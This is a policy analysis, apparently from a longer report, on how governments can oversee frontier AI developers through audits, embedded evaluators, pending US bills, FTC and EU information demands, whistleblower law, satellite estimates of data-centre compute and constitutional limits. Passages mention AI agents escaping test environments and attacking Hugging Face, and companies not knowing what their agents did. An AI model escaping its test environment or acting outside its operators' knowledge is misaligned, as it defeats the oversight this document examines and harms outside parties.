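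The White House has preferred a lighter arrangement. In late September President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a board committee and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who would assess their safety practices. NPR's list of signatories doesn't include Microsoft, which was one of the five major American developers in May.

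Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, but no court could enforce it. The word "or" in the promise also gives companies some leeway, because a firm that only runs tests on a model would count as an evaluator, even if it never asked who in the company had ignored a warning.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. That is a quick start, but a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 30 December, before the auditor had seen any records. The audits will be more useful if the task force also decides which standard the auditors apply, what they may see and whether officials receive their full reports.

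Many campaigners think no voluntary scheme will be enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others. They argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow", and that audits must be mandatory and independent. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argues that even sincere promises are hard to keep, because a company that spends time on safety risks falling behind one that doesn't.

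The best argument for the promises is that companies can act on them quickly. Anthropic had embedded evaluators at work within 11 weeks of Amodei's first essay, while Congress hasn't passed a law requiring them. Early arrangements also teach companies which kinds of access are practical, and lawmakers can copy those. But a company that can end the arrangement whenever it likes is most likely to do so when the evaluators find something embarrassing.

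### Audits under state law

Illinois will require audits from 2028. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide for AI companies, describes them as annual independent compliance audits. A compliance audit checks whether a company has done what the law and its own safety framework require. Because each company writes its own framework, a company that promises less could pass more easily. A yearly audit may also come long after a safeguard fails. If an auditor examined the records every January, a safeguard that staff switched off in February could go unnoticed for 11 months, about as long as Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for its contractors.

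California has begun by regulating the auditors. Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that can assess AI systems for safety and risk. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to speed up work on both laws, according to *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026).

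The two laws would help a company or an official find a competent auditor, but as described, neither requires a frontier developer to hire one. Under recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November, the state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown. The legislature would presumably have to pass new laws to put most of this into effect.

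### Three bills in Congress

Three federal bills would go further than either state has. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
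|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Reps. Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Rep. Maloy (Republican) | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who examines the models | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| When a model needs to pass | Tests before internal or external deployment | Approval before release | No general approval, but the government can block a dangerous model |
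| Standard | Safety standards set by the government | Conditions for a licence | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would put government staff inside the companies. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), they promise civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which would cover the kind of period when Anthropic was using Mythos Preview and outsiders knew nothing about it. CAISI could also require a company to keep meaningful human oversight of its research and limit how fast its models' capabilities grow. Officials could hardly enforce that limit without someone on site to measure the growth.

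Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The Act would require a licence for each advanced model before release. Schiff had praised the idea of independent monitors inside the companies in a September post, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). Requiring approval gives such monitors influence, because a company that refuses to cooperate can't sell its product. But the licence is tied to release, so a developer that kept its strongest model for its own research might not need one.

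Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act, the oldest of the three, in July. Under that version, WLRN reports, a new under secretary of commerce would have licensed private organisations to assess developers, and the commerce secretary could have suspended a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would also have moved regulation of frontier safety from California, New York and Illinois to the federal government, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined it.

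Government inspectors can use classified information about real attackers, and they do not depend on the companies for business. But the administration in power appoints their superiors and could tell them to treat a favoured company leniently. Private verifiers can pay higher salaries and are harder for a president to direct, but they compete for business from the companies they assess.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill but criticise its timetable. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months later. UK AISI estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks models can reliably complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the tasks would become about 14 times as long over those 18 months. Congress could let the evaluators start before the other measures, since placing a few people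 in five companies takes less preparation than writing a full set of safety standards.

None of these bills is likely to become law in its present form. Any that Congress hasn't passed will lapse when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but in the Senate they would need four Republicans to end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that stops most bills with fewer than 60 supporters. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding the veto would take up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, assuming every member voted and no Democrat defected.

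Developers are trying to influence the outcome. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. Six weeks later, Amodei's second essay supported independent tests with government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The criticism may have changed the company's position, or the company may find it easier to support strict rules in an essay than in a bill that might pass.

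### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to keep the company happy. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) measured this effect in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher.

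For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them all a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected honest reports.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar separation for AI, where companies now run their own safety evaluations or choose the outside firms that do. An independent clearinghouse would accredit evaluators and handle their funding. Nuclear plants and national banks already work on the same principle. They pay fees to the regulator that supervises them, but they can't choose their inspector or withhold the fees if the inspector is strict.

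The remedy may work less well for AI than it did in Gujarat. Anyone with the right instrument can check an auditor's reading of a chimney's smoke, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Assigning auditors at random also achieves little if only three or four firms are qualified. Even so, paying auditors a fixed fee from a common fund would remove their most obvious reason for leniency at almost no extra cost.

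### Inspectors who side with their hosts

Inspectors can lose their independence without taking bribes. They come to like the people they share offices with, rely on them for explanations, and may hope to work for them later. Regulators call this capture. In 2009, David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, led a confidential review of how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks before the financial crisis. One person he interviewed said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

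The usual remedies are to rotate inspectors and to make them wait before working for a company they inspected. The NRC moves its resident inspectors to another plant after seven years at most. A senior bank examiner can't take a job with the bank they examined for a year after leaving the government. Seven years would be far too long at an AI company, which may go through several generations of models in a single year. A one-year posting would fit better, though the evaluator might spend the first months learning how the company's systems work.

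It would help if evaluators worked in pairs, with one replaced every six months so that somebody always knows the systems. A second team outside the company, which doesn't know the staff, could read the same records. An outside team might also have helped at Davis-Besse, where people had grown used to the rust.

### Too few qualified people

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems already work for the companies that build them. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, which pays more than universities can.

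Inspection would require few people by the standards of other industries. Six evaluators at each of the five major American developers would make 30 people, less than half the team that the OCC had at JPMorgan alone. If each cost $500,000 a year in salary, equipment and support (an invented figure), the total would be $15 million. The companies could easily pay that, but it is one and a half times CAISI's annual budget, and the SAFE AI Act would also give the centre other work.

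A fee on large developers could cover the cost, and Congress could exempt evaluators from normal government pay limits. Borrowing staff from the companies would be quicker, but an engineer on loan from Google shouldn't inspect Google, and OpenAI would object to her inspecting its work. Rules against capture also make recruitment harder. A young researcher might not apply if she had to wait a year after the posting before joining a frontier developer. Paying her salary during that year would solve much of the problem and would be affordable with only 30 evaluators.

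### Trade secrets and stolen models

Each additional person with employee-like access could leak a training method or help a spy steal a model's weights. The developer bears much of the loss from a leak, so it has a fair reason to be careful about whom it lets in. Evaluators would also be attractive targets for foreign intelligence services, particularly if they worked inside several companies and knew the secrets of each.

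Most evaluators don't need a copy of the weights. They can work on the company's own machines, query models and search records there, and take away only written findings. Security clearances would help in choosing evaluators. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets they learn through their work, and Congress could extend that penalty to private evaluators. A rule against using one company's methods to advise another would only partly address the commercial worry, because evaluators would still remember what they had learned.

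These precautions create a problem, because a company that controls the machines can see every record an evaluator opens, and its staff could guess what she suspects before she has finished looking. The nuclear rule against announcing an inspector's arrival exists to prevent this kind of warning. A developer could keep the access logs it needs for security but let only a few members of its security team see them, and forbid those people to tell the teams under examination. The evaluator's employer should receive a copy of the logs so that it can later check whether anyone altered or deleted a record soon after she searched for it.

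## What can a government find out without the company's cooperation?

Even an evaluator on site depends on the company's machines and goodwill. A government that doubts what a company tells it can demand documents under threat of a fine, protect employees who want to talk, watch the buildings where companies train their models, or turn to its intelligence agencies. The company can't simply decline to take part in these efforts, though it can still delay, contest or mislead.

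### Demands for documents in Washington

The FTC can investigate business practices that may deceive American consumers or treat them unfairly. Its main tool is the civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that orders a company to hand over documents, answer written questions or send people to testify. The company can ask the commission to narrow or withdraw the demand. If it refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal judge to enforce it.

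The FTC began investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and confirmed the investigation on 30 September. On 14 October it sent demands of about 50 pages each to Anthropic and OpenAI. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands cover documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

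Such documents might show what the companies' own statements don't, such as whether anyone at Anthropic had the job of reading the network logs from its tests, or what OpenAI's staff wrote to each other in the 29 days before the company told Australia about the Medicare breach. The marketing material matters legally because a company that advertised a model as safe while its own tests suggested otherwise may have deceived its customers.

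The public has learned little from the investigation so far. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that by 4 November the FTC had taken no formal action against either company and had given no date for the testimony. The October demands went out 95 days after the attack on Hugging Face began.

An earlier inquiry was no faster. *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups* (O'Brien, 2024) describes compulsory orders that the FTC sent to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI in January 2024 about their investments and partnerships. FTC staff published their report a year later. When the FTC used the same kind of order in October 2026 to study personalised pricing, it gave companies 45 days to answer, and National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*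 advises recipients to consider petitioning to limit or quash the orders. Inquiries this slow can help establish who was responsible for a past failure, but they can't warn a hospital in time.

The FTC's mandate is also narrow. It is hard to describe a model that could help design a virus as a consumer protection problem if no customer has used it. And the investigation covers METR, an outside evaluator that both companies have used to study their incidents. If investigators can demand an evaluator's notes, a developer's staff may speak to evaluators less freely.

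A government can also learn about a company's risks from its securities filings. On the day the FTC demanded testimony, Anthropic was presenting its planned share sale to investors. Its filing warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. Anyone who sells shares to the public must disclose important risks, and investors can sue over misleading statements. But a risk counts as important only if it matters to investors, so a company could leave out a danger that falls mostly on other people.

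### What legislators can demand

Members of Congress often start with a letter, which a company can ignore. In September 2026 Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. A committee can also issue a subpoena, and no general rule lets a company withhold trade secrets from Congress.

The majority party controls that power. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats will take it over in both chambers on 3 January 2027, and lists the investigations that have been promised. Senator Ed Markey has indicated that his party will issue many subpoenas. Lau and colleagues report that the planned investigations cover AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents.

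Congress can struggle to enforce its subpoenas. If a witness defies one, the chamber can ask the Justice Department to prosecute for contempt, but the department answers to the president and may decline. The Senate can also go to court itself, which takes months. Even a cooperative witness meets only with committees whose chairmen are interested. In early December, congressional investigators interviewed Nvidia's chief executive and general counsel about chips that had reached China. The House Intelligence Committee did not take part, and its senior Democrat, Jim Himes, complained that the chairman's decision might delay getting to the truth.

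Australia's parliament learned a good deal about the Medicare breach from its own government's correspondence with OpenAI, but it couldn't get OpenAI's internal discussions this way. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, either house can fine a company up to A$25,000 for contempt, a negligible amount for OpenAI. Neither house has a practical way to summon an engineer from San Francisco.

### Binding questions from Brussels

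Until August 2026 the European Commission relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that, as of May, OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a hacking model, but Anthropic had not offered access to Mythos after four or five meetings.

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. Under the first of these powers, set out on its *Article 91* page, the Commission may ask a developer for the documents that the AI Act requires the developer to keep, and for anything else needed to judge whether it complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and name the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

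The AI Office can examine the model itself if the company's answers are insufficient or if the office's panel of independent scientists raises an alert. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office must first consult a board of national representatives. It can then appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can then require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. For some AI systems, such as a chatbot built by the same company as the model behind it, the AI Office can also inspect premises and interview people.

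*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the EU had sent its first requests by 26 August, to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Many of the questions were about copyright and training data. Developers of some of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. In an October interview, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). The American testing centre has no comparable right to question Chinese developers.

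On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic another set of questions, this time asking how many incidents there had been over the summer, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained that both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. One reason was that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

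A company can't disclose what it doesn't know, but a binding question can force it to search its records, and the fine for an incomplete answer gives it a reason to search properly. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through a search of its records, which it had begun without an order from a regulator.

KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to the European Commission's requests for information arrived on 24 November, 136 days after the attack on Hugging Face began. In early December, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

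The companies could challenge those proceedings, because the AI Act contains exemptions for research. Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover a model that is still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who agrees that the rules don't apply during tests, but argues that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. That reading would let the Commission ask about an unreleased model only after the model had caused trouble outside the test environment. A broader reading relies on Article 55 of the Act, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that arise during development. Judges will probably have to decide which reading applies.

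### What employees can reveal

Investigators have to know roughly what to ask for, whereas an employee can tell them about something they had never thought of. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from staff discussions about the company's technology. OpenAI told its employees and board that April, but not the public or the FBI. It believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The break-in bears directly on the theft of models, but the public learned of it only because two people familiar with it spoke to the *New York Times*, which reported it in July 2024.

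California's SB 53 is meant to get such information to officials sooner. It protects "covered employees", people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53. It also may not use a contract to prevent the disclosure. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates on the company's response, and pass the reports to their directors every quarter.

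These protections leave out many people who might notice something. An engineer who maintains the access system could find a model that has no safeguards and that only three executives can use, but assessing risk may not be part of her job. Contractors who rate a model's answers aren't employees. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee, but only for reports of broken laws or rules. From 2027, the state's attorney general must publish an annual anonymised summary of reports from covered employees, so outsiders can't yet tell whether anyone has used the new protection.

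Dangerous behaviour is harder for employees to report when it is lawful. In 2024 current and former staff of AI companies objected in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity" while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, quotes the letter in arguing that employees should have a secure line to a federal body such as CAISI for reporting when a company's actions don't match its stated commitments or threaten national security.

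The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with members of both parties in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. It would cover contractors and both current and former employees. They could report a security weakness that might let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. Someone who lost a job over a report could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court for reinstatement and double back pay. Like the other pending bills, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

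People who work with AI providers can already report possible violations securely to the European Union's AI Office through a Whistleblower Tool, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office promises confidentiality, and an engineer in California could presumably use the tool too. If her employer identified and fired her anyway, she would probably have to rely on American law, because Europe's rules against retaliation are written for people who work in Europe.

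Confidentiality agreements discourage people from speaking out even where no court would enforce them. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to criticise the company. One employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the requirement and released former staff from it. Two months later whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to get the company's permission before giving information to federal officials.

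Federal law already limits such agreements. An SEC rule bars companies from obstructing people who want to report securities violations. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, nobody is liable for giving a trade secret to an official in confidence if the only purpose is to report a suspected violation of the law. But few engineers know these rules, and a frightening clause may silence someone who can't afford a lawyer. A simple remedy would be to require every AI company to state the exceptions in its contracts, along with the address of an official who can receive a report.

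CSET also suggests compensating whistleblowers for the damage to their careers. The SEC gives them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. At those rates, a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000 from California's highest fine, much less than the equity a senior researcher could forfeit, so a reward fund for AI would need a different source of money.

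An employee's report is only a lead, because she may have seen only one part of a project, misunderstood it or fallen out with her manager. Officials need someone who can judge a technical claim, and a legal way to follow it up without revealing who made it. A tip followed by a precise request under Article 91 would probably achieve more than either alone.

### Watching the buildings

Data centres for training AI are hard to hide, because they draw as much electricity as a city and give off nearly all of it as heat. In 2025 residents of Memphis were arguing about the gas turbines that powered Colossus, xAI's first large data centre there. The mayor said 15 were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, hired an aircraft with a thermal camera and counted 33 that were hot.

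Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks such sites with satellite images, building permits and companies' announcements. It estimates a site's power largely from the size and number of its cooling units. In September 2026 it ranked Colossus 2, also in the Memphis area, as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts (MW). From this figure an official could work out how quickly the site could do 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training that brings a model under the American state laws:

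time = 10²⁶ ÷ (number of chips × top speed of a chip × share of that speed used)

A government can estimate the number of chips at a site by dividing the site's power by the power each chip needs. Elon Musk said in July 2025 that the first batch for Colossus 2 would be 550,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips. Hewlett Packard Enterprise lists its rack of 72 GB200 chips at 132 kilowatts (kW), or about 1.83 kW per chip. Google reports that cooling and other overheads add 9% in its data centres, while the average in the Uptime Institute's 2024 survey was 56%. Each chip therefore accounts for 2.0 to 2.9 kW of the site's power.

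Nvidia gives the chip's top speed as 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second when it calculates with 16-bit numbers, and twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. No training run reaches that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data. Meta reported reaching 38% to 43% of the top speed when training Llama 3. Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model gives 46% for PaLM and 21% for OpenAI's older GPT-3.

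| | Slow case | Middle case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per chip, with overheads | 2.86 kW | 2.0 kW | 2.0 kW |
| Chips at 946 MW | 331,000 | 473,000 | 473,000 |
| Top speed per chip (operations a second) | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Share of top speed used | 21% | 40% | 46% |
| Whole site (useful operations a second) | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 4.7 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Time to reach 10²⁶ | 6.7 days | 2.4 days | 1.1 days |

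The whole site could therefore cross the legal threshold in about one to seven days. The fast case is optimistic because it applies PaLM's efficiency to 8-bit calculation. The estimate also assumes that every chip works on the same run and that Epoch's figure includes cooling. Even so, an official can conclude that the site's owner can train models far above the threshold. In the middle case, a 90-day run would reach about 3.7 × 10²⁷ operations, 37 times the threshold.

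The estimate doesn't show what the site is doing. The same chips could be training one large model, training 20 small ones or answering customers' questions, and the building would look the same from above. The amount of compute also doesn't show whether the resulting model can break into a bank, whether it has safeguards or who uses it. If the owner rents out part of the site, an official may not even know whose model is inside. Minute-by-minute power records might help to distinguish a long training run from customers' use, which tends to rise and fall with the working day, but a company could mix the two.

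Smaller sites are also much harder to notice. At the middle speed, a company could reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days with about 13,000 chips and 26 MW, less than 3% of Colossus 2's power. Many ordinary data centres are larger than that. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At those rates, an equally capable model would need only about 0.4 to 9 MW a year later, over the same 90 days. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many small sites. Internet providers might spot the unusual traffic between them, but Barnett expects that a competent adversary could disguise it.

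Officials can also follow the chips from the factory. Very few plants make them, and Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips that companies have already sold on. The United States keeps records of exports to China because sellers need licences. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. Sellers need no such licence to supply a company in Texas, and smuggled chips don't appear in official records. In November Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

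Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, know who their large customers are and how many chips each one uses. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reports would not have covered training runs by American developers. In November 2026 the department issued an interim rule against a related loophole, through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in data centres abroad.

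A government can also learn from the movements of researchers. Barnett points out that relatively few researchers can advance the most capable models, so a government would struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. The same reasoning applies to a company. If 30 well-known specialists stopped publishing and moved to the same small start-up, an attentive official might guess its plans before it bought any chips.

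### Why American spies can't simply look

Jay Clayton, who leads the SI Force, also oversees the American intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence, but his position gives those agencies no new power over American companies. The limits on the agencies date largely from the 1970s, when a Senate committee under Frank Church found, among other abuses, that three private companies had given the NSA copies of millions of telegrams over several decades.

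Executive Order 12333 of 1981 sets the general rules for American intelligence agencies. It treats a corporation formed in the United States as a "United States person" unless a foreign government directs and controls it, so OpenAI has much the same protection as an American citizen. Agencies may collect information about such a company if the information is public or the company consents. The NSA can test models under the voluntary scheme because the companies consent. Agencies may also collect foreign intelligence, but inside the country only the FBI may do so to learn about Americans' domestic activities. By law, the CIA has no police or subpoena powers and no role in internal security.

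To wiretap someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence, the government generally has to convince a special court that there is probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. A Californian company that trains a dangerous model is neither. The government also needs a warrant if it wiretaps the company for domestic security, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States District Court* (1972).

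Intelligence agencies can look for foreigners who are interested in American companies. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that intelligence officials had concluded a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia's chips, was a Chinese intelligence asset. An agency that watches foreign hackers might also discover a stolen model on their computers before the developer notices the theft. Intelligence could therefore be the best source of information about theft, but it is close to useless for learning about a dangerous test result that never leaves the developer's building.

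The rules are much looser for a developer in Beijing, since foreign companies abroad generally can't invoke the American constitution. The United States may lawfully spy on its rivals' laboratories, but it has to ask or order its own to provide information. Other governments' laws may likewise allow them to spy on OpenAI, because it is foreign to them. But they would risk prosecutions in the United States and a quarrel with the country whose companies they rely on for access to new models.

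### Inspections and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the owner, but it said the agency could get a warrant without evidence that the firm had broken a rule, as long as it used a neutral plan to choose which firms to inspect.

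Inspectors can enter without a warrant in industries with a long history of close regulation, if a law limits when and what they may inspect. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), which struck down surprise checks of hotel guest registers, the Supreme Court noted that it had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a scrapyard for cars. AI development has almost no history of regulation, so a law that let officials inspect a laboratory without a warrant would be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. A law that required a judge to approve inspections in advance would be much safer, and if the judge could act quickly and in secret, the company would get no warning.

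The legal standard for demanding documents is lower. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), which concerned the FTC, the Supreme Court said that an agency may ask for records even out of "nothing more than official curiosity", as long as the request is within the agency's authority, reasonably relevant and not too vague. The 50-page demands to Anthropic and OpenAI would probably pass this test if they relate to consumer harm.

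The government usually doesn't need a warrant to watch a site from above. The Environmental Protection Agency hired a plane to photograph a chemical plant after Dow refused to let it in, and in *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986) the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this was not a search. The majority warned that the government might need a warrant to use equipment unavailable to the public, such as satellites. Anyone can now buy satellite images, so officials could use the kind that Epoch relies on with little legal risk. But a secret sensor that could detect what the chips were calculating would again raise the question of a warrant.

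### Forced disclosure and the First Amendment

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and companies have that right too. Courts readily allow the state to require plain facts in advertising, such as a price or a warning, but are more suspicious of laws that make a company give its opinion on a disputed subject.

Two 2024 decisions by a federal appeals court suggest what limits courts might place on requiring AI companies to report to the government. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that California probably couldn't make social media companies report to the state on how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it objected to a law that required online businesses to assess how their products might harm children and to give the assessment to the attorney general on request. The court treated this requirement as forced speech even though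 the state had to keep the assessments confidential.

A developer could use that reasoning against a law that asks it to describe the catastrophic risks of its models. In December 2025, xAI sued California on First Amendment grounds over a different law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. California could answer that both social media cases depended on what users were allowed to say or see, whereas a report on a model's hacking ability describes a product, as a car maker's crash test results do. That answer would be stronger if the law asked for facts, such as test scores, incident dates and the number of people with access to a model, and left officials to judge how dangerous the model is.

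A judge can also block a demand because of the government's motive. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a group that monitors the press, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that it expected the government to keep scrutinizing it disproportionately. If the company could show that officials had singled it out for its public views on AI policy, it might persuade a judge to stop an otherwise lawful demand.

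## What can go wrong once a government has the information?

Even if every developer tells the truth, a government can mishandle what it learns. A company's warning protects people only if an official understands it and passes it to someone who can act. Officials could also let the information be stolen, or misuse it for purposes unrelated to safety.

### Too few people to judge the results

In the United States, CAISI is mainly responsible for understanding frontier models, and its budget is small. U.S. House members (2026) wrote in April that Congress had given the centre $10 million, out of $1.85 billion for its parent agency. NIST (2026) put the figure at $11.0 million in June, and IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million. At $500,000 a year per specialist, the invented figure used above for embedded evaluators, these sums would pay for 20 to 30 people.

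Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT. That number of models isn't directly comparable with CAISI's 40 or more assessments, because the two bodies count different things. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office employed more than 125 people, but these include lawyers and economists, and the office also enforces rules on copyright and transparency.

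The administration has asked Congress to raise the centre's budget to $28.0 million for the 2027 fiscal year, which would still be about a third of the British institute's. NIST says the increase is meant to speed up innovation, spread American AI globally and achieve "marketplace dominance" over foreign competitors, so some of the money could go to promoting American products instead of testing them.

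The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the White House removed him after realising he had worked there. A Commerce Department official was vaguer, thanking Burns and saying the department had decided to move in a different direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). A spokesman praised the scientific leadership of Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science.

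Fall resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

A government has good reason to look closely at a candidate who used to work for a company he would be testing. The usual remedy is recusal, meaning he takes no part in decisions about that company. Burns would have had to stay out of decisions about two of the five major American developers, a serious handicap for a director. But a rule against hiring anyone from a frontier developer would exclude most of the people who understand the models.

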